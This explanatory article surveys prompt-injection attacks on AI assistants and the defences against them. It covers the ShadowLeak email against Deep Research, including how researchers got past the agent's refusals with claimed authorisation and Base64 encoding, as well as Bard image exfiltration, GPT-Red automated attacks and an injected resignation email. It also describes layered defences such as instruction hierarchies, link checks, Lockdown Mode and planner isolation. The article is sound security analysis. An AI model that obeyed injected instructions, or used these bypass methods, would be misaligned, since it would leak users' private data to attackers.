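Some software that handles people's conversations has no connection with the AI company. An app with a familiar name and a similar logo can pass questions to a genuine model, so the answers look right, while keeping a copy of everything. Browser extensions can copy conversations even more easily, because many have the user's permission to read every page.

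In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension with more than six million users, had been collecting their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants since an update in July. Soon afterwards OX Security described two Chrome extensions, with about 900,000 users between them, that imitated a legitimate AI sidebar and sent users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to an outside server every half hour.

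Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the extension reads the conversation after the browser has decrypted it. The AI company sees an ordinary customer on an ordinary device. Browser makers and employers can do the most about it, because browser makers decide which extensions their stores offer and employers can restrict which ones their staff install.

### Old faults with known remedies

Engineers knew how to prevent each of these faults long before ChatGPT existed.

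| Case | Fault | Standard remedy | Repair | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cache, 2023 | One user received another's data | Check who owns a record before showing it | Patched the same week | Some users, by accident |
| Outbound channel | Sealed containers could look up any name | Allow lookups of approved names only | February 20, 2026 | None found |
| Shared internal server | Customers' containers could exchange notes | Make shared servers read-only | OpenAI retired the server | None reported |
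| Shared link | A library obeyed messages from any sender | Check the sender and remove code from the message | Reported October 18, fixed October 26, 2026 | None reported |
| Meta's support assistant | Reset links went to unverified addresses | Send links only to the address on file | Disabled in early June 2026, after about six weeks of attacks | At least 20,225 people notified |
| Mixpanel | A phishing message gave access to customer data | Phishing-resistant logins, and less data for suppliers | OpenAI dropped the supplier | Developers and some ChatGPT users |

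None of the remedies requires an advance in AI, whereas David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Check Point's attacks involved both kinds of problem, since they worked only because the model followed an attacker's text. OpenAI stopped both attacks by closing the channel, without having to make the model more resistant to prompt injection.

The confirmed thefts used simple methods: a request to a support chatbot, a phishing text, malware on home computers and browser extensions that collected excessive data. As far as anyone has reported, only researchers used the elaborate attacks on ChatGPT. This is limited evidence of safety, particularly for the outbound channel, which left no trace that a victim could see. Elaborate attacks are also getting easier to carry out. Hacktron needed three people, a commercially available model and less than three days to get from a public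 help forum to OpenAI's internal code.

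## Training the model to ignore instructions hidden in what it reads

Closing one channel, as OpenAI did after Check Point's reports, does not make the model harder to deceive. Companies therefore also train their models to ignore instructions from third parties, and they screen incoming text for such instructions.

### ShadowLeak

Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode launched in February 2025, spends up to half an hour reading web pages and documents and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail. Researchers at the security firm Radware wrote an email that read like routine office business, with the subject "Restructuring Package – Action Items". The email contained instructions for Deep Research. Radware's *ShadowLeak* explains that an attacker could hide these from the recipient, for instance in white letters on a white background. The instructions directed the agent to find an employee's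 name and address elsewhere in the mailbox and to open a web address containing both. The researchers called this web address a "compliance validation system", but it led to a server the attacker controlled.

The attack began when the mailbox's owner asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee. The agent read the planted email along with the genuine ones and sent out the data. The owner never had to open the email and saw no sign of the leak. An employer's network monitoring would not have detected the leak, because the request came from OpenAI's servers.

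The agent had refused cruder versions, both a plain request to send the data and one presented as the user's own. The researchers made progress by asking the agent which tools it had and by reading the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. In the final version they named the browsing tool, asserted that the agent had full authorisation and told it to keep trying after errors. They also told it to convert the data to Base64, claiming this was for security. Anyone can reverse Base64, so it doesn't protect the data, but the software that carried out the agent's request now received only a meaningless string.

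Radware reports that this version worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports a 50% success rate for one user request. Neither company gives the number of trials. Radware had several versions of the email, which may explain the difference. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. Radware had not seen anyone exploit it, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*.

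Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first academic account of such attacks in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* credits them with the term "indirect prompt injection".

### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Parameterised queries, the standard protection against SQL injection, work because the database fixes what a command does before it receives the visitor's text. David C recalls that these attacks peaked around 2010 and that websites widely adopted safer methods only after a decade of break-ins. He fears the same will happen with AI products.

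To block ShadowLeak in the same way, ChatGPT would have to determine what the user was asking for before it read the mailbox, and then treat every email only as information. A language model has no separate stage for interpreting the request, because it processes the request and the emails as one text.

David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special permissions on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may be a poor use for a language model.

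A strict split would also make assistants less useful. Someone who asks an assistant to handle the tasks in a manager's email wants it to act on text that another person wrote. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that a model could resist injection by never following instructions from less trusted text, but that this would greatly damage its ability to follow instructions.

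### A permanent weakness or a fault of present designs?

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that models cannot prevent every injection if they turn all text into the same kind of numbers, whoever wrote it, as current models do. The proof combines three results. Nobody can reliably recover a passage's origin from those numbers. Untrusted text always enters the calculation that determines what the model does. Training on a finite set of examples cannot guarantee the right response to an instruction that can be phrased in unlimited ways.

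The proof covers only designs that do not enforce a separation between instructions and data, and the paper calls for designs that do. It compares the problem to buffer overflows, a memory fault that programmers contained only after decades of partial defences and the adoption of safer programming languages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists candidate designs, including blocks of text that cannot trigger actions and a calculation that tracks where each passage came from. A mature design would let a model learn from a web page without letting the page change the model's goals or permissions.

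In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because injections can contain both commands and lies. The ShadowLeak email included a command to open a web address, along with false claims about why this was proper. A new design might keep assistants from following commands in emails, but a fake bill with a new account number could still fool them, as it fools people. Obeying injected commands may therefore be a problem only in present designs, while deception will remain possible as long as assistants rely on what strangers write.

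### Ranking instructions by who gave them

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state mathematically how OpenAI's ranking, from system messages down to tool results, settles conflicts between instructions. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that the i-th source's instructions allow, starting with the highest rank. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply remains, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

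Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the user asks for an answer in Spanish, and a web page contains an instruction to print the PIN. The system message rules out any reply containing the PIN, and the user's request rules out any reply that isn't in Spanish. None of the remaining replies can also follow the web page's instruction, so the model ignores it.

This rule alone would not stop ShadowLeak. A request to summarise emails does not conflict with an instruction to also open a web address, so the rule would let the model follow that instruction unless a higher-ranked source had forbidden it. Wallace and colleagues addressed this in training by treating every instruction a model found while browsing as hostile.

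Researchers created two kinds of training example for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For harmless instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts with different levels of authority and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request in one piece. For hostile ones, they planted commands in search results and trained the model to answer as it would have without them. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, even though the training included no jailbreaks. However, the model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

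Guo and colleagues tried to prevent this side effect in their later work on GPT-5-Mini. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A model that learns to refuse anything involving a password would score well on tests of keeping passwords secret, so the researchers added harmless tasks that look forbidden, such as one where the password is explicitly not confidential. Without these tasks, the model's average robustness score rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its helpfulness score on sensitive requests dropped from 77% to 61%, so publishing only the robustness score would have made the worse model look better.

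The team also paid 127 people to try to make the models break rules such as keeping a PIN secret. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and 52 against the trained version. When a second copy of the trained model checked each reply, their success rate fell to 7.1%.

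For injections in tool results, Guo and colleagues used a fixed collection of attacks. The model's score on that collection rose from 44% to 100%, but its score on an outside test, CyberSecEval 2, rose only from 88% to 91%. A perfect score on a fixed collection is also weak evidence that a model will resist attacks written later. When the team trained an attacking model against the improved GPT-5-Mini on their rule-breaking tasks, the attacking model's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

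The ranking also depends on the application labelling each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that if the application puts a stranger's text under a privileged label, the training helps the attacker, because the model has learned to give text with that label more weight. Even when the labels are correct, text that imitates the style of a more trusted source gains that source's authority, as Ye and colleagues found.

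### Gemini's defences against attackers who adapt

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker knows about a defence and works around it. They wrote fictional conversations in which a user mentions private information, such as a passport number, and then asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar event containing the attacker's text. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that sends the correct information to the attacker. The attacker does not know the information in advance, so a single text has to work across hundreds of conversations.

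Three automated methods searched for such texts. In the first, a model wrote an attack and used the probability that Gemini would comply to improve the wording. The second added random tokens and kept those that raised this probability. The third, called TAP, relied only on Gemini's replies to test many rewordings and discard weak ones. In every setting, at least one method succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defences in over 70% of conversations, and a highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

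The team then tested how well eight defences stopped attacks that used a calendar event to steal a passport number. The table gives the success rate of the best of the three attack methods, first for attacks prepared against the undefended model and then for attacks prepared against the defence.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks prepared without the defence | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
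| Examples | Describes injections to Gemini before it reads the outside text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text and tells Gemini not to trust instructions in it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the outside text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells Gemini, after the outside text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects text with improbable sequences of words | 99.8% | 75.0% |
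| Self-reflection | Asks Gemini whether an attack has taken place | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Check against the outside text | Has a separate model judge whether Gemini obeyed instructions in it | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Check against the user's request | Has a separate model judge whether the response fits the request, without seeing the outside text | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adapted attacks did better than the old ones against six of the eight defences. Shi and colleagues suspect that the other two defences disrupted the search for new attacks without blocking the old ones. A real attacker could use either kind, so the higher figure in each row is the one that matters.

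The check against the user's request did best, probably because the attacker's text never reaches the model that makes the judgement. The warning also worked well, though it would hinder a user who wants to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues think both kinds of defence may work better in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one action, than against a longer attack.

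Google also trained Gemini itself to resist hidden instructions. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) calls this "model hardening". The team generated thousands of successful attacks in varied conversations. To get a correct response to each, they added the warning and kept the responses in which Gemini did what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples without the warning, and also used reinforcement learning.

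The success rate of attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only those attacks. When they prepared new attacks against Gemini 2.5, TAP succeeded in 53.6% of the email tests, down from 99.8%, and in 94.6% of the calendar tests, down from 100%. The training had included the email function but not the calendar one, so some of the resistance may not have carried over to an unfamiliar tool. The attack that added random tokens almost stopped working. Across all three methods and both settings, the average success rate fell from 89% to 42%.

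Hardening and the warning together worked better than either did alone, and cut TAP's success in the calendar tests to 6.2%. All these figures are for the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's product. The team also found that some newer, more capable models were easier to attack because they followed instructions better, including the attacker's.

### Training one model to attack another

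An attacker who keeps adapting will eventually get past training on a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained a language model to keep inventing new ones against the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI describes the procedure:

1. The attacking model proposes a hostile text, for example an email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on this text and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
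3. The attacking model reads the record, revises the text and tries again, repeating this several times before it commits to a final attack.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacking model when its attack succeeds, so it improves over time.
5. OpenAI retrains the browser agent, concentrating on the attacks that still work, and the search resumes.

OpenAI does not show these full records to outsiders, which gives its own attacker an advantage over criminals. Radware had made progress on ShadowLeak partly because ChatGPT displayed some of its reasoning.

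This system found an attack in which an email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI retrained the agent and had released the new version to all Atlas users by December 2025.

Its successor, GPT-Red, trains against several defending models while they train against it (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The researchers used several defenders because training against only one often produced an attacker that repeated the same few tricks. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds. A defender earns one for resisting the attack while still completing the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything. GPT-Red may change only what a real attacker could plausibly reach, such as one search result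 or the body of one email. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models.

An early version of GPT-Red learned to write text resembling the defending model's own private reasoning, which the defending model then acted on. Ye and colleagues independently found the same confusion. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

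In a replica of a public contest, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. It also got the AI agent running a working vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it said that human experts consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. GPT-Red's result is evidence against this when the scenario is already set, but Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of scenarios that GPT-Red would not.

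GPT-5.6's measured robustness depends on the test. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and on fewer than 4% of its indirect ones in the contest scenarios. These low rates partly reflect its training against GPT-Red. On strong attacks and whole types of task that OpenAI had kept out of the training, its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, though some of the failures were due to faulty grading. GPT-Red also had less practice with images and with attacks spread over several messages. The paper describes robustness as "far from solved".

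### Screening incoming text

Companies also use classifiers to look for injections in outside text before or while the model reads it. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes classifiers that scan all untrusted content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When they flag something, the system adjusts Claude's behaviour. An automated attacker with 100 attempts per scenario succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 when it was protected by these classifiers and the company's training against injections. Anthropic says this "still represents meaningful risk".

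OpenAI argues that such filters miss the most effective attacks because these now resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. Early injections were often blunt commands added to a web page. The ShadowLeak email covered job descriptions and budgets and included a request to send employee details to a compliance system. A filter cannot determine from the email alone whether the company has such a system. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

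The argument is strongest against filters that look for suspicious wording. David C warns against blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways. Stricter filters also cause more false alarms. Google set its perplexity filter to flag 1% of harmless text, and most attacks still got through. At that rate, an assistant that reads 100 ordinary emails a day would have about one false alarm daily.

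Filters still help against known attacks. OpenAI can update its monitors faster than it can retrain a model, and the monitors sometimes catch people testing an injection on ChatGPT before they use it elsewhere. Software can also strip out invisible text, which would expose or remove a command written in white letters. Radware recommends this but considers it far less effective against attacks like its own than monitoring whether the agent's actions still match the user's goal.

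Extra safeguards do not always help a model that is already well trained to ignore hidden instructions. Guo and colleagues found that several simple ones, such as repeating the main instructions after the outside text, made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with little loss of ability. The same safeguards improved the trained version less and reduced its ability more, and some made it less robust. However, a monitor on the model's replies did slow an attacking model that was learning to break it.

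OpenAI says that most of the attempts it knows of to steal data through ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses. For the rest, the company relies on link checks and user approvals, which can work even when neither the model nor a filter recognises the attack.

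## Limiting the damage when the model is deceived

An application can block a harmful action even after an attacker has fooled the model into attempting it. OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer-service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to or threaten the worker, so the employer expects a few undeserved refunds and uses software to limit how much each customer can receive, even if the worker believes the lie.

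OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security, to decide where such limits belong. A source is a place where an attacker's text can enter, such as an incoming email. A sink is an action that becomes dangerous when that text controls it, such as sending a message or opening a web address. An attack needs both a source and a sink. A company can do little about the sources, because much of an assistant's work is reading what other people wrote, but it can control what happens at the sinks. OpenAI aims to ensure that no dangerous action or transfer of sensitive data happens silently.

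Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents data theft. He considers the third by far the easiest to restrict without making the product much less useful.

### How a shared document made Bard leak a conversation

In 2023 Google connected Bard to its users' documents and email. Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, soon found that this let attackers use a Google document as a source and Bard's ability to show images in its answers as a sink. A stranger can share a Google document with someone without asking.

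Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes an attack in which Bard read a shared document and followed its instructions to include an image in the answer and write the first words of the conversation into the image's web address. The user's browser loaded the image without a click, which sent those words to the server named in the address.

As a defence, Google allowed Bard's page to load images only from approved domains, including Google's own. But Google also lets the public run small programs on its domains, and Rehberger wrote one that saved whatever it received. Because the program ran on an approved domain, the restriction did not block it.

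Rehberger reported the flaw on September 19, 2023, and Google confirmed the fix a month later. Google had not changed the list, and Bard still displayed images, so he guessed that a new filter was keeping conversation data out of image addresses.

### OpenAI's link check

ChatGPT had a similar weakness. Rehberger reported it in early 2023 and recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI showed little interest in fixing it. Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat in May 2023. OpenAI added a first check in December 2023, but Rehberger found ways around it, and OpenAI had left it out of the Mac and iPhone apps. OpenAI introduced a stricter version around August 2025.

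OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the principle behind the current check. If an address was already public, independently of anyone's conversation, it is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. The check works as follows:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the public addresses it finds. It has no access to conversations or accounts.
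2. When the assistant is about to load an address without being asked, the application looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the assistant loads it.
4. If it isn't, the application either tells the assistant to try something else or shows the user a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

The web address of a newspaper article about rents would pass the check, but the same address with a tenant's email address added to the end would fail, because the crawler has never encountered it. The check doesn't have to detect the private data, so encoding it, as the researchers did in ShadowLeak, would not get it through. Rehberger understands that ChatGPT also accepts, for the length of a chat, any web address the user typed in.

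A list of trusted websites would be simpler, but the Bard leak shows one way such a list can fail. OpenAI adds that many reputable sites offer redirects, which forward a visitor to another address, so a request can begin at a trusted site and end at an attacker's server. People also visit far more sites than any list contains, so a strict list produces frequent false alarms, and users learn to click through the warnings.

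The check is meant only to stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. A page that passes can still contain lies or hidden instructions. The agent can also still leak a little information through its choice of which public pages to open. Rehberger says OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. He suggests that the assistant keep a temporary copy of each page, or refuse to visit the same address twice in a session, which would make the leak slower and less reliable.

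The check also works only where OpenAI has installed it. It covers pages that the Atlas browser opens and searches in Deep Research. Small applications that ChatGPT builds run in a sandbox that prompts the user before allowing unexpected communication. Neither safeguard covered the domain-name lookups that Check Point Research exploited.

### Google's output cleaning

Google checks Gemini's answer before displaying it. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), one program finds images stored on outside servers and does not load them. This blocks the type of sink that Rehberger used, whatever the image's address contains. It also blocks harmless outside images, whereas OpenAI's check allows images that its crawler has already found.

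Google relies partly on Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, to check links. If Gemini summarises an email containing a suspicious link, the summary shows "suspicious link removed" instead. This is less disruptive than OpenAI's check because an unfamiliar link can stay in the answer, but a new site with no bad reputation may get through. OpenAI's check would stop the assistant from automatically loading a new address even if nobody had reported it.

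OpenAI's check covers requests that the assistant makes on its own, while Google's link removal keeps the user from clicking a bad link in the answer. Before some other actions, such as deleting calendar events, Gemini lists what it is about to do and asks the user to confirm. When a defence blocks something, Gemini can show a notice with a link to an explanation.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, to people willing to give up features. It launched the setting on February 13, 2026 for organisations such as large companies, universities and healthcare providers. On June 4 it began extending it to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) names executives and security teams at prominent organisations as the intended users and calls the setting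 "not necessary for most users".

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Uses only stored copies of pages | Results may be out of date or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT doesn't fetch images from the web and may not show any in ordinary answers | Fewer illustrated answers, though users can still upload and generate images |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off | No long research reports or tasks carried out on websites |
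| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's drafting workspace | No network access, even if the user would approve it | No small applications that need live data |
| File downloads | Off | The user must upload files by hand |
| Connectors on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections | No shopping agents, and less use of mail and files |

For example, the mode lets ChatGPT read only copies of web pages that OpenAI already holds, so no request leaves OpenAI's network and an attacker's server receives nothing. This protection holds even if an injection has completely deceived the model, because the model doesn't control the restriction.

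Even with Lockdown Mode on, an injection can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting does not affect memory or the network access of the coding tool Codex. Users can also switch it off for a single chat. That makes the mode easier to use, but a user who runs into a missing feature may switch it off while a malicious document is open.

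In large organisations, administrators decide which connectors remain available in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's advice helps them identify connectors that an attacker could use to extract data. OpenAI rates reading through a trusted app as a medium risk, and writing through one as a high risk if an outsider might see the result, because an attacker could collect stolen data from a public comment or a shared record they can read.

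For everyone else, OpenAI relies partly on its "Elevated Risk" labels. For example, a developer who lets Codex use the internet sees the label beside the setting, with an explanation of the risks. The label helps the developer decide whether to turn on internet access, but it doesn't stop attacks once access is on. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that security advances have made the feature safe enough for general use.

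Check Point discovered a gap in Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI closed it on September 18, 2026. The gap was in the Preview feature, whose sandbox is meant to block contact with outside servers unless the user agrees. The Hacker News reported that certain pop-up windows escaped the restrictions of both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode. An attacker could have used a malicious prompt, custom GPT or shared chat to open such a window and send out the conversation. In the desktop application, this could happen without a click. The attacker could also have shown a fake ChatGPT update in the window to trick the user into installing malware.

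OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. The flaw does not undermine the idea of taking decisions away from the model, but it shows that such a control covers only the ways out its designers have thought of. ChatGPT often gains new features, which could open others.

### What the mode implies about the default settings

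Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because its rules don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could deceive. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a sufficiently determined attempt to steal data. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, wrote that the mode "is not meant for everyone" but is worth its drawbacks for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they hold.

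The two statements are compatible. Few people would accept a version without agent mode or live browsing if the default settings already stopped determined attackers. OpenAI does not claim that the default settings do this, and it warns on its help page that even Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". The open question is how many users need the stronger protection. OpenAI's answer makes sense if determined attackers concentrate on prominent people, but it is less reassuring about an attack that takes months to develop and then costs almost nothing to send to another million mailboxes.

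### Approval prompts and the habit of clicking

Many safeguards rely on the user to approve an action. In Atlas, the agent asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email. OpenAI advises people to check that the action is correct and that any information it shares is appropriate. It also recommends narrow requests, because hidden instructions can more easily influence an agent that has permission to take "whatever action is needed."

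Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, approve 97% of such requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. To measure how carefully people read them, Anthropic had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

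Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, and they may have cared less about a test environment than about their own files. A request to run a command is also harder to judge than a request to email a named person. Even so, a company that relies on users to stop half of the dangerous actions would need evidence that its own prompts work much better than these.

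Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, has a classifier review each action, block risky ones and let the rest proceed. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. Anthropic made it the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 and announced in October that it would become the default in most Claude apps. The company designed the comparison and sells the product, so it has an interest in the result, but the gap is very wide.

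A classifier can also miss attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved it, the miss rate was 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it changes important live systems.

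Asking users fewer, more informative questions may help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security, but they suggest that people read the plans. OpenAI's link warning is also informative, because it shows the address that ChatGPT would send.

### Browsing without the user's logins

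A browser agent can do less harm if it lacks access to the user's accounts. In the logged-out mode of Atlas, the agent visits websites without the user's credentials, so a page that deceives it cannot make it read the user's mail or transfer money from their bank. OpenAI recommends this mode whenever a task doesn't require an account. It works for comparing the prices of washing machines, but not for sorting a mailbox, which requires a login.

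When Atlas launched, Stuckey said logged-in mode was most appropriate for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites". Even a trusted site, such as a mail service, can display text from strangers. Willison, who quoted Stuckey's explanation, worried that OpenAI's phrase "defense in depth" (several layers of protection) would create a false sense of security. He wrote that if an attack is harder but still possible, someone will get through.

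### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Under all these controls, a single model still reads untrusted text and decides what to do next. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing this work between two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text directly, while a quarantined model reads that text but can only return values, such as a date or a name.

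CaMeL, a 2025 research design, develops this into a complete system. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to find the letting agent's latest email and add the viewing to the calendar.

1. The planning model sees the request but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the agent's latest email, extracts the date and time, and creates a calendar entry.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
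3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the date and time.
4. The interpreter has attached labels to these values, recording where they came from and who may see them. It checks the labels against a set of rules before it creates the entry.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the tenant's bank statements, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step for forwarding anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control flow integrity, meaning that the plan alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. The property does not protect against false information, so if the email gives the wrong time, the program still enters it in the calendar.

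CaMeL's best-known results come from AgentDojo, a test in which agents do simulated office tasks while attackers plant instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. No injection of the kinds it was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive. Its developers also showed that information can leak indirectly through side channels.

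The loss may be greater than seven percentage points on everyday tasks, because a planner that cannot read a manager's email cannot plan the tasks in it. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on more open-ended tasks, in which some of the instructions an agent encounters are helpful. Nearly all the defences that had looked almost perfect on earlier tests performed badly.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are even harder to protect this way, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a program in advance with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for an AgentDojo task. The system retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as done if any of five attempts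 succeeded. With a single attempt, it retained 28%.

The researchers then attacked their own system by placing a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already contained a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's website. The attack added no new action to the plan, but it used false information to control which branch the agent took. Having a second model check the screen did not reliably prevent this. Clicks are harder to restrict than email, because a rule can specify who may receive an email, but a click at a given point on the screen could do anything.

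Looser designs keep the assistant more useful. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores the untrusted material and may pass only short hints to a second agent, which acts. A larger hint allowance improves performance but increases the risk. The design greatly reduced successful attacks in tests, but it offers no formal guarantee.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested designs of this kind on fixed collections of attacks. Twelve earlier defences, which relied on the model or on filters, also looked strong on such tests, until attackers who knew how they worked defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of an adapted attack on Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time.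 They used one small model and one handwritten attack, so they call the result consistent with the idea that fixed rules are harder to beat, but not proof of it.

### Adding up the layers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a criminal sends 10,000 malicious emails to people whose assistants read their mail. The model follows the instructions in 2% of the emails, which leads to 200 attempts to send out data. A link check stops 95% of those attempts, leaving 10. Users decline half of those 10, so 5 attacks succeed, or one for every 2,000 emails sent.

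The 50% assumed in the last step is generous. If users declined only 13.6% of attacks, as in Anthropic's experiment, about 9 would succeed instead of 5. That is still a small number. The multiplication is a larger source of error, because it is correct only if 95% is the share that the link check stops among attacks that have already fooled the model, and 50% is the share that users decline among attacks that have passed both earlier layers. A company that measures each layer separately, on a general collection of attacks, doesn't know those numbers.

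In Anthropic's counts, the testers refused 137 (15%) of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that it missed. If the two checks had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Six is a small count, but it suggests that the testers did worst on the commands where a second check would have mattered most.

A capable attacker makes the problem much worse by designing a single email to pass every layer. The attacker can open an account, test different versions of the email and keep whatever works. The same plausible story about a compliance check may deceive both the model and the user. The story has no effect on the link check, but the attacker can avoid that check by having the assistant forward the data by email instead.

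| Stage | 10,000 assorted emails | 10,000 copies of one carefully designed email |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows the instructions | 2%, leaving 200 | 60%, leaving 6,000 |
| The link check fails to stop the attempt | 5%, leaving 10 | 100%, leaving 6,000 |
| The user approves | 50%, leaving 5 | 90%, leaving 5,400 |

The two columns can describe the same product in the same week. If five emails in 10,000 succeed, every email may have had the same tiny chance of working. Or those five may work nearly every time, in which case a criminal who identifies them will send copies to everyone.

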